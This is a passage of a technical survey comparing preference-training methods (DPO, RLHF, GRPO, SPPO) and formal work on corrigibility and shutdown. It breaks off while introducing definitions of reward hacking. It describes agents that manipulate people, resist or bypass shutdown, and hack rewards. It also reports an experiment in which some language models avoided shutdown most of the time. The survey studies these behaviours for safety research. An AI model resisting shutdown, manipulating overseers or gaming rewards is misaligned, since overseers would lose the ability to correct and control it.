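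For a real language model, Z(x) is a sum over every possible text, which is far too large to compute. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) avoids computing it. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β log Z(x) is the same in both, so it cancels. In the example, the log-ratios alone give A a reward of 0.84 and B a reward of −0.16. Both are 0.16 too low, but their difference is still 1.

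People's choices therefore depend on the optimal policy directly, with no separate reward function. Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts the model in training, π, in place of π* and adjusts it to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the loss to minimize is

−log σ(β log(π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x))).

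Training on this loss is ordinary supervised learning. Developers need no reward model, and the language model does not have to generate new responses during training.

### What the equivalence assumes

The proof assumes that a single reward function explains everyone's choices through the Bradley–Terry model and that the reference policy gives every response a nonzero probability. In practice, the two methods reach the same policy only if the data are also plentiful and varied, the models can represent the true reward and the optimal policy, and training finds the best solution.

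Rafailov and colleagues proved that any reward function can be written as a log-ratio after adding an amount that depends only on the prompt. This addition changes neither people's predicted choices nor the best policy, much as shaping left the delivery robot's best policy unchanged. If the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, DPO still has a unique optimum, but *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that this optimum generally has no exact formula and must be defined relative to how developers sample the responses that people compare.

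Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that equivalence also requires the best RLHF policy to favor the responses people prefer. The policy may not do so, because the penalty can outweigh the reward. In the example, people prefer A 73 percent of the time, but the best policy produces it only 23 percent of the time. Yang and colleagues conclude that in such cases the two methods have fundamentally different objectives.

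The example does not support that conclusion. If 73 percent of the recorded choices favor A, the DPO loss is lowest when the two log-ratios differ by exactly 1, which again gives A a probability of 23 percent. The argument for a difference seems to depend on treating every recorded preference as certain. If every choice favored A, DPO would push its probability toward 100 percent, but the reward that RLHF fits to the same choices would also grow without limit. The condition is better read as a warning about both methods, since it identifies when their shared optimum favors responses that people reject.

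### A family of variants

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. DPO was much simpler to run than RLHF with PPO (proximal policy optimization, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm), controlled the sentiment of text better, and did at least as well on summaries and short dialogues.

Other researchers then changed one part of the DPO loss at a time. IPO replaced the logistic function with a square, SimPO removed the reference policy, and KTO replaced comparisons with separate "good" and "bad" labels. By March 2025 there was enough work on DPO to fill a review, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025). Of 33 methods in a later comparison, 25 date from 2024 or 2025. Some of these are based on reinforcement learning rather than DPO, but the variants that edit DPO's formula are clear evidence that the translation redirected research.

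It had less effect on the largest models. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues observed in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) that developers of the most capable models still almost always trained a reward model and then used reinforcement learning.

### Opal: a procedure for comparing losses

Gaikwad compares 33 methods in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025, revised 2026). His procedure, Opal, either reduces a method to a standard form or produces a small counterexample showing that no such reduction exists.

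Opal starts from the *margin*, the preferred response's score minus the rejected response's score. In DPO, a response's score is β times its log-ratio. Gaikwad describes each method as a series of three operations on the margin, each of which must meet one condition.

| Operation | Effect on the margin | Condition | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add | Adds a term, such as a penalty for length | The term is a difference between two scores, one for each response | A beats B by 2 and B beats C by 3, but A beats C by only 4 |
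| Reweight | Multiplies the margin by a weight | The weight depends only on the prompt | Two pairs of responses to one prompt have different weights |
| Link | Passes the margin through a function, such as the logistic | The function always rises or always falls | A function falls and then rises |

If a method meets all three conditions, its operations can be merged into one score for each response, one weight for each prompt and one link function. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the margins, so Opal shifts the scores to sum to 0. The result is the method's *canonical form*, and Opal counts two methods as equivalent if their canonical forms match.

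If a method fails a condition, Opal returns a *witness*, a counterexample that anyone can check by arithmetic. In the first failure above, the margins around the cycle from A to B to C and back to A sum to 2 + 3 − 4 = 1. If the scores were consistent, the sum would be 0.

| Result | Methods | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Same form as DPO | DPO, SPPO, Nash-MD, INPO, DNO, APO, RSO, XPO, cDPO, rDPO | 10 |
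| Reducible to another form | SimPO and ORPO share one, IPO and IPO-MD share another, and 11 methods have their own | 15 |
| Fails a condition | GRPO, RLOO, KTO, WPO, BCO | 5 |
| Outside Opal's scope | RTO, PPO-based RLHF, ReMax | 3 |

Gaikwad labels the last eight methods irreducible, but explains that the label means something different for the final three. None of these three has a margin between two complete responses, because RTO scores each word or part of a word separately and the other two score each response on its own. Opal has not proved them different from DPO. One of them is PPO-based RLHF, from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO, so Opal can neither confirm nor refute the original equivalence.

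At least one of the other verdicts is doubtful even by Opal's own rules. Gaikwad lists IPO as meeting all three conditions, but IPO's link function, (margin − 1)², falls until the margin reaches 1 and then rises.

### The witness for GRPO

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) attracted wide attention after the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train its reasoning model R1. For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses, and each receives a reward. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Training makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

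Consider two responses with rewards of 1 and 0, first on their own and then with a third response that earns 5.

| Rewards in the group | Average | Standard deviation | Normalized rewards for 1 and 0 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 and −1 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 5 | 2 | 2.16 | −0.46 and −0.93 | 0.46 |

The same pair has a gap of 2 in one group and about 0.46 in the other. In the larger group, training makes the response that earned a reward of 1 less likely. No method that meets Opal's conditions can give the same pair different gaps in different groups, because its margin depends only on the prompt and the two responses. Gaikwad's own example uses four responses, and the gap between two of them drops from 2 to about 0.9.

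Other researchers have proved that GRPO and DPO are closely related. Suppose each response is simply right or wrong, and k of the G responses in a group are right. A GRPO step then equals

(√(k(G − k))/G) × (average push toward the right responses − average push toward the wrong ones),

if one ignores a cap that GRPO places on large updates. Like DPO, it raises one set of responses against another. From this, *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) concludes that GRPO and DPO are equivalent for each pair "up to positive weighting".

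This does not contradict Gaikwad's result, because Opal does not allow a pair's weight to depend on the rest of the group, while the theorem allows any positive weight. In a group of four, for example, the first factor is 0.50 if two responses are right and 0.43 if only one is. The theorem shows that the two methods push a given pair in the same direction, but not that they end with the same policy, because conflicts between pairs can resolve differently under different weights. GRPO also compares the model's own latest responses, while standard DPO uses a fixed collection.

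The link also has practical consequences. A 2025 paper by Yihong Wu and co-authors is subtitled "Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO", although Gaikwad cites it in support of a difference. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the paper found that groups of 2 answers work as well as groups of 16 and require an eighth as much generated text. The guide warns that this works best when the model gets between 30 and 70 percent of attempts right. If it gets only 10 percent right, 82 percent of pairs provide no contrast because both answers are right or both are wrong, compared with 19 percent of groups of 16. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) also found that training fluctuated more with groups of 2 than with larger groups.

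### Is SPPO really DPO?

Opal's most surprising result is that SPPO (self-play preference optimization) is the same as DPO. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPPO for human preferences that no single score can explain. SPPO treats training as a game in which two policies compete to produce the preferred response. It aims for a Nash equilibrium, here a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

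In each round, SPPO estimates how often a response would beat the current policy's responses. It then moves that response's log-ratio toward a target that is positive if the response wins more than half the time and negative if it wins less often. For a single comparison with a clear winner, let a and b be β times the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses. The DPO loss is −log σ(a − b), and the SPPO loss is (a − ½)² + (b + ½)².

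| Effect of training | a | b | DPO loss | SPPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response more likely, rejected one less likely | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Both responses less likely | −1 | −2 | 0.31 | 4.5 |

SPPO can distinguish these outcomes, but DPO cannot because it uses only the difference a − b. Wu and colleagues chose their loss for this reason, citing evidence that DPO sometimes makes the rejected response less likely without making the preferred one more likely. Gaikwad rewrites SPPO in terms of the margin "after simplification", but the original loss is not a function of the margin.

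Gaikwad might reply that Opal's standard of equivalence is deliberately coarse, since it asks only whether two methods rank responses in the same order. By that standard, a policy that gives the better of two answers 51 percent of the time matches one that gives it 99 percent of the time. But SPPO and DPO can disagree even about the order. Suppose people compare three responses and disagree as follows:

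- 60 percent prefer A to B and B to C.
- 30 percent prefer B to C and C to A.
- 10 percent prefer C to B and B to A.

A beats B and C 60 percent of the time each, so always giving A is the Nash equilibrium. B beats C 90 percent of the time and A 40 percent, so its average of 65 percent is higher than A's 60. If people compare every pair equally often, a single reward function fitted to their choices ranks B first. DPO and RLHF therefore favor B when the penalty is weak, while SPPO and Nash-MD, another game-based method in Opal's largest group, aim for A.

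Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, show that the difference can be large. They measure the worst-case ratio between the highest average satisfaction any policy could achieve and the average satisfaction each training method achieves. For Nash learning, the approach behind Nash-MD, this ratio grows only in proportion to how sharply people's choices reflect what they value. For RLHF and DPO, it can grow exponentially or without limit, depending on how developers sample the pairs. If one reward function explained everyone's choices and there were no penalty, both approaches would pick the same best response. Opal's grouping is therefore reasonable only under the assumption of a single reward function, which the game-based methods were designed to avoid.

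### The same optimum, but different results

Swamy and colleagues proved their own version of the equivalence between RLHF and DPO. The two methods produce the same policy if their models can express the same set of reward functions, an exact solution exists, and the optimal policies can be reached. A reward model also cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the choices used to train it. By this reasoning, the extra stage in RLHF should bring no benefit.

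Two-stage training nevertheless did clearly better in their experiments. They trained Pythia language models to summarize text, using the same starting model, human choices and optimizer for both approaches. The one-stage version was standard DPO. In the two-stage version, the policy wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, a reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and worst. A separate AI judge, GPT-4o, preferred the two-stage results. A round of two-stage training also improved a model that had already finished standard DPO, without any new human data.

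| Proposed explanation | Evidence against it, or what it leaves open |
|---|---|
| The policy's new responses add information | The reward model that ranks them learned from the same human choices |
| DPO fails to stay close to the reference policy | The gap remained when both versions used the same form of penalty |
| Extra examples make the best policy easier to find | Nearly three times as many examples barely helped |
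| Reward models make better use of varied data | Two-stage training still improved on DPO when all the responses came from one model |
| Reward models judge unfamiliar responses better | They did, but they also did better on familiar ones, which this does not explain |

Swamy and colleagues favor a sixth explanation, that judging a summary is easier than writing one. Training tends to find a simple reward model, and the second stage then searches only among policies that are best for some simple reward, while DPO has to search among all policies. They found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries nearly as well as a reward model the same size as the policy. They say this explanation has the least evidence against it, though they tested it mainly on summaries.

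*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods without assuming that the models are powerful enough. With unlimited data, the better method depends on which model is too limited.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the best policy** | Both methods are optimal | DPO is at least as good |
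| **Policy cannot** | RLHF is at least as good | Either can be better |

Tests with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 agreed with these predictions. The researchers limited the policy by freezing half its layers and the reward model by training only its last layers.

A policy is also harder to learn than a reward model of the same size. A reward model can give a finished response a single score, but a policy has to choose the first word based on everything that might follow, so it must learn the reward together with the reference policy's likely continuations. Shi and colleagues constructed a task in which the reward depends on only k of d possible features. With n comparisons, reward learning has an error of about (k log d)/n, while DPO's is about d/n. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, DPO's error is roughly fourteen times larger, ignoring constant factors.

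That advantage requires fitting the reward with a limit on the number of features it uses. The guarantee for a more practical method is only about √(k log d/n), which is no better than DPO's error when n is larger than d². The proof that DPO cannot do better applies only to roughly that range. So the result shows that a large gap is possible, but not that developers will see one. In the experiments, though, the reward model outperformed DPO as the number of comparisons fell from 9,000 to 1,000.

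Even models with the same optimum can approach it differently. Shi and colleagues found that online DPO, in which the policy keeps generating new responses for comparison, fell further behind RLHF as they increased the scale of the rewards, although neither model was too limited.

Standard DPO has a further weakness, which the second row of the SPPO table illustrates. If both responses in a comparison become less likely, their lost probability must go to other responses, perhaps ones nobody has judged. The DPO loss does not depend on where that probability goes. RLHF calculates its penalty from the responses the policy produces, so it penalizes the policy for producing responses that are unlikely under the reference. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) cites a theorem that DPO needs data covering the responses any policy might produce, while online reinforcement learning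 needs data covering only those the best policy would produce.

### Do unifications multiply?

Opal is one of many frameworks for organizing these methods. Gaikwad lists five others: ΨPO, GPO, RPO, RainbowPO and the framework by Raheja and Pochhi. These frameworks have different aims. RainbowPO, for example, divides DPO's variants into seven design choices so that developers can combine the best ones, whereas Opal tests whether two methods are the same.

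But some of the unifying frameworks also conflict. Raheja and Pochhi sort methods by their model of preferences, their way of staying near a reference policy and their source of data. They describe DPO, IPO, KTO, SimPO, ORPO and GRPO as special cases of ΨPO, while Opal finds that KTO and GRPO do not fit a common form with the rest. Raheja and Pochhi's supporting theorem covers only DPO, IPO and an earlier method called SLiC-HF. Their general formula applies a convex function to DPO's margin, which is how Gaikwad describes GPO, so the frameworks themselves need translating into one another.

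*Beyond RLHF* (2025) instead assumes that there is an ideal language model and that people tend to prefer whichever response that model would give more often. Training then means recovering the ideal model from people's choices. Three methods do this with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. They resemble DPO, REBEL, and RLHF with an added term that rewards variety. Ordinary RLHF does not recover the ideal model even with unlimited data. This does not contradict the 2023 proof, which took the RLHF objective as the goal and concerned other ways to reach it.

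*Beyond RLHF* offers another explanation of why RLHF tends to outperform DPO, namely that the paper's version of RLHF has a stronger guarantee. There are now at least four explanations of this gap: simple rewards, limited models or data, poor coverage, and different guarantees. They could all be partly right, but each depends on the assumptions of its own framework, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

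The same has happened on a smaller scale with GRPO. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derived the formula for right and wrong answers in March. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derived it again in July and used it to relate three versions of GRPO, and *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* followed in September. An earlier paper, *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025), had instead identified GRPO with a model that scores the steps of an answer.

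These proofs often also lead to new methods. Yang and colleagues followed their theorem with "constrained preference optimization", or CPO, an abbreviation that another method in Gaikwad's comparison had used since 2024. *Beyond RLHF* proposed three new objectives, and *AMIR-GRPO* (2026) added a DPO-style comparison to GRPO. Gaikwad did not propose a training method, and there is little sign so far that Opal has led researchers to merge existing ones. In June 2026, *S-SPPO* refined SPPO and still described it as a way around DPO's limitations, which was reasonable given the differences between the two losses. The proof behind DPO had a much larger effect, probably because it let developers skip an expensive stage of training, whereas a finding that two existing methods are equivalent saves them little.

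## Proofs that compare without merging: corrigibility and shutdown

Researchers who study shutdown have used proofs to measure very different methods against one standard, whereas most proofs about preference training concern whether two methods are the same. Some of these researchers try to make an agent indifferent to whether people shut it down. Others make the agent uncertain about what people want, so that it has reason to let them decide. In 2023, two researchers put both approaches into one causal model and proved what an agent must do to be safe to shut down. The approaches nevertheless stayed separate, and later authors have mostly kept their own definitions.

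### Two lists of criteria

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set out two lists of requirements. The first is informal. A corrigible agent should

1. tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off
2. not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers
3. tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons, or at least report that they are broken
4. preserve people's ability to correct it, even as it builds new systems or changes itself.

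The second list concerns only a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, have no incentive to prevent or cause a press, build only subagents that also obey the button, and otherwise pursue its ordinary goal. Unlike the first list, this one has no general ban on deception, but it does require the agent to pursue its ordinary goal. Later authors have drawn on both lists, so two designs that meet "the 2015 criteria" may meet different requirements.

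### Making an agent indifferent

Suppose U_N is the agent's ordinary utility function and U_S rewards shutting down. The simplest design switches from U_N to U_S when someone presses the shutdown button. But if shutting down is worth less to the agent than carrying on, it has reason to stop people from pressing the button. If shutting down is worth more, it has reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by behaving alarmingly.

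Stuart Armstrong proposed a correction that makes the two cases equally valuable. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyzed, the agent's utility is

U_N if nobody presses the button, and
U_S + f if somebody does, where f = E[U_N | no press] − E[U_S | press].

E is the expected value, given the agent's first action. Like Holtman's balancing term in the car factory, f makes up the difference, so the agent expects the same value with or without a press. Soares and colleagues proved that this agent shuts down after a press, and that it will not give up any ordinary utility to make a press more or less likely.

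They also found two failures, both caused by the correction f. In the first, an agent writing software for heavy construction machinery could make the machinery stop when someone presses the button, but it will not accept even the slightest inconvenience to do so. Machinery that can't stop lowers the value of the shutdown case, but f rises to compensate.

In the second, the agent is about to see a coin toss worth 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. It could also build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. Then, if nobody presses the button, the coin must have landed heads, so E[U_N | no press] is 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, as if arranging to shut down after tails made tails less likely.

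*Causal indifference*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, repairs both failures. The agent maximizes

E[U_N | do(no press)] + E[U_S | do(press)],

where "do" means that someone sets the button from outside, whatever would otherwise have happened. Setting the button tells the agent nothing about the coin, so the arm no longer helps. The second term gives the agent a reason to build machinery that can stop.

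*Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, takes a related approach to agents that are still learning. It describes a robot that can sort boxes indoors or earn more reward by carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. If the robot treats these interruptions as part of its task, it learns to stay indoors.

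"Safely Interruptible Agents" represents an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own policy. In a situation that calls for interruption, the agent follows a fixed interruption policy with probability θ and its own policy otherwise. An agent is *safely interruptible* if, as θ rises toward 1, it still learns to act as if nobody would interrupt it again.

One of Orseau and Armstrong's examples has a discount factor of 0.5. An agent can earn 0.9 at every step by staying where it is, for a return of 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. It can earn 1 at every step by visiting a second place, for a return of 2. If people interrupt it there at least half the time, and it earns 0 when they do, the return is below 1.8. An agent that takes interruptions into account stays put, so nobody ever interrupts it. A safely interruptible agent keeps going to the second place. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning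 is safely interruptible if it keeps exploring enough. SARSA, which learns from the actions it actually takes, needs a simple change first.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where three of the people who wrote *Corrigibility* worked, welcomed this result in *new paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) as "a new angle of attack on the problem of corrigibility". But the result assumes that the designers gave the agent a correct reward function, whereas Soares and colleagues wanted a shutdown button because the agent's goal might be wrong. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) later separated three aims within this line of work: rewards that depend on an event the agent has no incentive to influence, agents that act as if an event could never happen, and smooth changes from one reward function to another.

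### Making an agent uncertain

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues objected that indifference could at best leave a robot with no preference about its off switch. They wanted the robot to have a positive reason to keep the switch working. In their game, a robot considers an action worth U to a person. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability for each possible value. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

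Suppose a robot is about to book a flight for someone. It believes the booking has a 70 percent chance of being worth 4 to that person and a 30 percent chance of being worth −6.

| Robot's choice | Booking is good (70%) | Booking is bad (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book at once | 4 | −6 | 1.0 |
| Wait for the person | 4 | 0 | 2.8 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is best because the person will stop the booking only if it is bad. In general, the robot's incentive to wait is

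Δ = E[p(U) U] − max(E[U], 0),

where p(U) is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead. Here Δ = 2.8 − 1.0 = 1.8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that Δ is never negative if the person is rational, and that it is positive if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

The result depends on how reliable the person is. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 2.8 − 4.6e, so the robot books at once when e exceeds about 39 percent. If the robot were 95 percent sure that the booking was good, it would stop waiting when e exceeded 7 percent. The designer may want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. But a robot that is wrongly confident will also withhold the off switch from a sensible adult.

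Soares and colleagues had already argued that uncertainty was not enough to make a system accept shutdown. They imagined a system that tries to maximize people's inner satisfaction but is unsure what satisfies them. It would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist being turned off when its programmers wanted it to stop drugging people. Its uncertainty about the facts doesn't help, because the programmers' error was in how they told it to interpret those facts.

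### One shutdown problem for both

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) models shutdown as a chain of causes. The agent's first decision affects the person's request, the request affects the agent's second decision, that decision affects whether the agent shuts down, and whether it shuts down affects how much the person benefits. The second decision is separate from shutdown, so the model covers an agent that tries to obey but has already built subagents that won't stop. The model also includes the formula at each node, so it can express the difference between safe and unsafe agents that Holtman could not show in a diagram.

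An agent is *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

- *Obedience*: if the person requests shutdown, the agent and any subagents shut down. This must hold even when the request comes from outside the normal course of events.
- *Vigilance*: the person requests shutdown whenever, given what they can observe, they would expect to be better off if the agent shut down. The agent must act in a way that keeps the person vigilant.
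- *Caution*: if the agent shut down, the person's expected benefit would be at least 0, the level that counts as neutral.

Without the caution requirement, an agent could make itself indispensable, for instance by taking over an electricity network, so that a vigilant person would never have reason to request shutdown.

Carey and Everitt proved that a shutdown instructable agent has a non-negative expected benefit. In each situation the person might observe, if shutdown would be better, the vigilant person requests it and the obedient agent complies. Otherwise, the agent's behavior is already at least as good for the person as shutting down. The expected benefit is therefore at least that of shutdown in every situation, and so also on average. The caution condition requires the average benefit of shutdown to be at least 0, so the agent's is too.

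A *shutdown aligned* agent shuts down whenever it should, whether or not anyone asks. Every shutdown instructable agent is shutdown aligned, which is a one-way theorem of the kind described earlier. The converse requires further conditions, including that the agent remains uncertain about what the person wants. A related theorem states that an agent meets the obedience and vigilance conditions if and only if the person would still do at least as well as under shutdown after a change of mind that does not make them less vigilant.

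Their example is a chatbot that manipulates a user's request and then does the opposite of what the user asks. It works out what the user really wants and shuts down when it should, so it is shutdown aligned. But if the user came to care only about being obeyed, the expected benefit would fall to −1, compared with 0 for shutting down.

### How the three methods compare

The table uses the four informal criteria and combines Carey and Everitt's account of each method with the 2015 theorems. The off-switch game is based on the cooperative inverse reinforcement learning framework.

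| Criterion | Utility indifference | Causal indifference | Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts shutdown | Yes, if it is still able to | Yes | In some simple games |
| Avoids manipulation | No | No | In some simple games |
| Maintains the switch | No | Yes, so that it can carry out a request | In some simple games |
| Keeps subagents stoppable | No | Yes | In some simple games |
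| Example of failure | Machinery that won't stop | Manipulation that pays for another reason | A wrong model of the person |

In the example for causal indifference, the agent gets more ordinary reward if it manipulates a person. Half the time, the person wants the agent to shut down, but after being manipulated they sometimes fail to ask, which can leave them worse off by 4. Causal indifference removes any motive to influence the request, but the agent still manipulates the person for the extra reward. The person's expected benefit is −1/4, so shutting down would have been better for them. Utility indifference fails in the same way.

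In the example for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person wants one of three actions, and manipulation scrambles their answer. The agent gains a little by manipulating and believes it can unscramble the answer. If it is wrong about how the scrambling works, the expected benefit is −2/3. An agent that did not manipulate the person and did as they asked would earn 2/3 no matter how the scrambling works.

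Carey and Everitt also proved that each method meets their standard, or part of it, under certain conditions. The theorems for both kinds of indifference assume that an indifferent agent keeps the person vigilant, which is much of what a designer would want to prove. The theorem for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the agent has learned exactly what the person wants, and guarantees only alignment.

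They also proposed a method that always works when a suitable policy exists. The agent can maximize any reward, as long as its policy satisfies obedience, vigilance and caution. But vigilance and caution are defined by what is truly good for the person. A designer who could specify that could have the agent maximize it directly, so the method is more useful as a goal to aim for than as a way to build an agent.

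### What the definition leaves out

Under the 2015 criteria, an agent must not *attempt* to manipulate people. The 2023 definition covers only behavior and its results, not intentions. Carey and Everitt chose this partly because behavior is easier to test, since testing it doesn't require inspecting the agent's internals or assuming that the agent maximizes utility.

The definition rules out threats, lies and withheld information that would stop a person from requesting a needed shutdown. It allows other manipulation if the agent does enough good to outweigh it. For example, an agent could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. It could even manipulate a person into being vigilant. Shutdown instructability also depends on both the agent and the particular person, so an agent that is safe with an attentive supervisor may not be safe with a careless one.

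### Later work

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) extended the off-switch game to cases in which the robot knows things the person does not. In one example, an assistant has code for deleting files. Only the person knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and the table shows the value of running the code in each.

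| Operating system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person's best response is to allow the code only on version 2.0, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The assistant does better if it runs old code without asking and waits only with new code, for an average of (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. So even an assistant that shares the goals of a perfectly rational person can have reason to bypass the off switch.

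Under the 2023 definitions, the assistant that always waits is shutdown instructable, so the theorem guarantees that its benefit is non-negative, and here the benefit is 1. The better policy is not obedient, because no request can stop the old code. The theorem guarantees that control does no harm on average, but the person may have to give up some benefit to keep it.

More information doesn't always lead to more deference. In a variant with three operating systems, telling the person exactly which one is running raises the best average payoff from 1 to 4/3, but the assistant waits less often. Garber and colleagues cite the 2023 definitions and say they are studying the effects of information, not comparing algorithms. They also warn that a shared payoff may not capture everything people care about, citing the comparison of 17 formalisms led by Subramani.

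Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, draws on both older lines of work and the 2023 definition. The agent has five utilities, ranked by weight: waiting for the person, preserving the off switch, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. Suppose the weights are 23, 13, 12, 11 and 1. In the file example, waiting scores +1 on the first utility and acting scores −1, a difference of 46 after weighting. The task payoffs differ by at most 10, so the assistant always waits. If it can also tell the person which code it has, the person runs only code that matches the system, and the average payoff is (3 + 5)/4 = 2. This is consistent with Garber and colleagues' proof that an assistant able to communicate everything it observes can always defer without loss.

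Nayebi proved that, for a single decision, the design meets every condition in the second 2015 list except the one about subagents, which a longer version of the model covers. Nayebi then assumed vigilance and caution and used the 2023 theorem to conclude that the person benefits.

This translation loses some of the original meaning. Carey and Everitt's agent can receive a shutdown request and ignore it. In Nayebi's single-step model, however, every state that follows such a request counts as "shut down", so an assistant that waits is obedient by definition, and the hard part of obedience is assumed.

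Nayebi also proved that corrigibility and benefit are independent. This is consistent with the 2023 theorem because the 2015 criteria do not require the person to be vigilant or shutdown to be harmless, so a corrigible agent can still do harm if nobody uses the switch.

Philosophers have started from other definitions. Goldstein and Robinson's *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes agents whose only final goal is to be shut down, which the second 2015 list would forbid. It argues that designers can prevent such agents from manipulating people into shutting them down. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) cites this proposal and a critique of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

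Elliott Thornley proposes agents that have no preference between futures of different lengths. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents of this kind to collect coins in small grids, where pressing a button delays shutdown. The agents learned to choose at random between a short run and a long one, and to collect as many coins as they could in either. Thorstad objects that choosing at random can mean collecting far fewer coins. If a short run yields 1 coin and a long run 10, an agent that chooses each half the time averages 5.5 coins, while one that always extends its run gets 10.

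Thorstad also restates the problem so that the agent must accept shutdown when its actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, but may encourage people to shut it down. A person's urgent request would be evidence of danger, so an agent that cares about people might comply without special training. This argument comes from the off-switch line of research.

| Work | Relation to earlier work | Why the agent accepts shutdown |
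|---|---|---|
| Garber and colleagues | Extends the off-switch game | The person may know something it doesn't |
| Nayebi | Combines the 2015 criteria, the extended game and the 2023 theorem | Deference outranks the task |
| Goldstein and Robinson | Starts afresh, then compares the result with the 2015 framework | Shutdown is its only final goal |
| Cullen and colleagues | Builds on Thornley's proposal | It has no preference about how long it runs |
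| Thorstad | Redefines the problem and borrows from the off-switch line | The request is evidence of danger |

### Why the lines stay apart

The researchers knew of one another's work. Armstrong co-wrote both *Corrigibility* and the paper on safe interruptibility. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared their game with the 2015 results, and Carey and Everitt thanked Soares for comments.

The lack of a shared test is part of the explanation. The 2023 definition is a formal test, but nobody can apply all of it to a real system without knowing what is truly good for the person. Experiments so far measure something narrower. In one that Thorstad discusses, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown between 88 and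 95 percent of the time. When the prompt included an instruction to allow shutdown, the rates fell to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. The experiment tests obedience but not vigilance or caution. *ShutdownMod: Turning Any Trajectory into a Shutdown Evaluation* (2026), which cites this experiment, aims at a more general test.

A better test alone would not unite these lines of work, because they also address different questions. Safe interruptibility concerns whether interruptions distort learning, the off-switch game concerns when deference is best for the person, and the 2023 definition concerns which behavior keeps the person in control. This explains why Garber and colleagues could cite that definition without needing it. Nayebi, however, needed it to link accepting shutdown to benefiting the person.

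The biggest obstacle to merging the two main lines is that they give an agent incompatible reasons to obey. The flight-booking robot would give up as much as 1.8 to keep its off switch working, because it expects to learn from the person's decision. An agent with utility indifference would give up nothing, because its correction term cancels the value of being able to shut down. The indifferent agent shuts down even when the person is wrong to ask, while the robot bypasses a person it considers too unreliable. Carey and Everitt could compare the two approaches because their definition doesn't depend on an agent's reasons, but a designer still has to choose one.

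## Experiments: do rival definitions of reward hacking pick out the same behavior?

A proof can show that whatever one definition counts as reward hacking also counts under another, but not how often trained systems produce the cases on which the two disagree, or how bad those cases are. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, who gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), wrote that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking" and called for extensive experiments to find out when hacking happens in practice.

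*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) illustrates reward hacking informally with a cleaning robot that earns reward for not seeing any mess, and so closes its eyes. Since 2022, researchers have defined the idea mathematically in at least three ways, each comparing the agent's behavior with something different. They usually call the observed reward the *proxy* and the intended reward the *true* reward.

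### Three definitions

Skalse and colleagues start with an environment and a set of policies. Two reward functions are *hackable* if the set contains policies π and π' with

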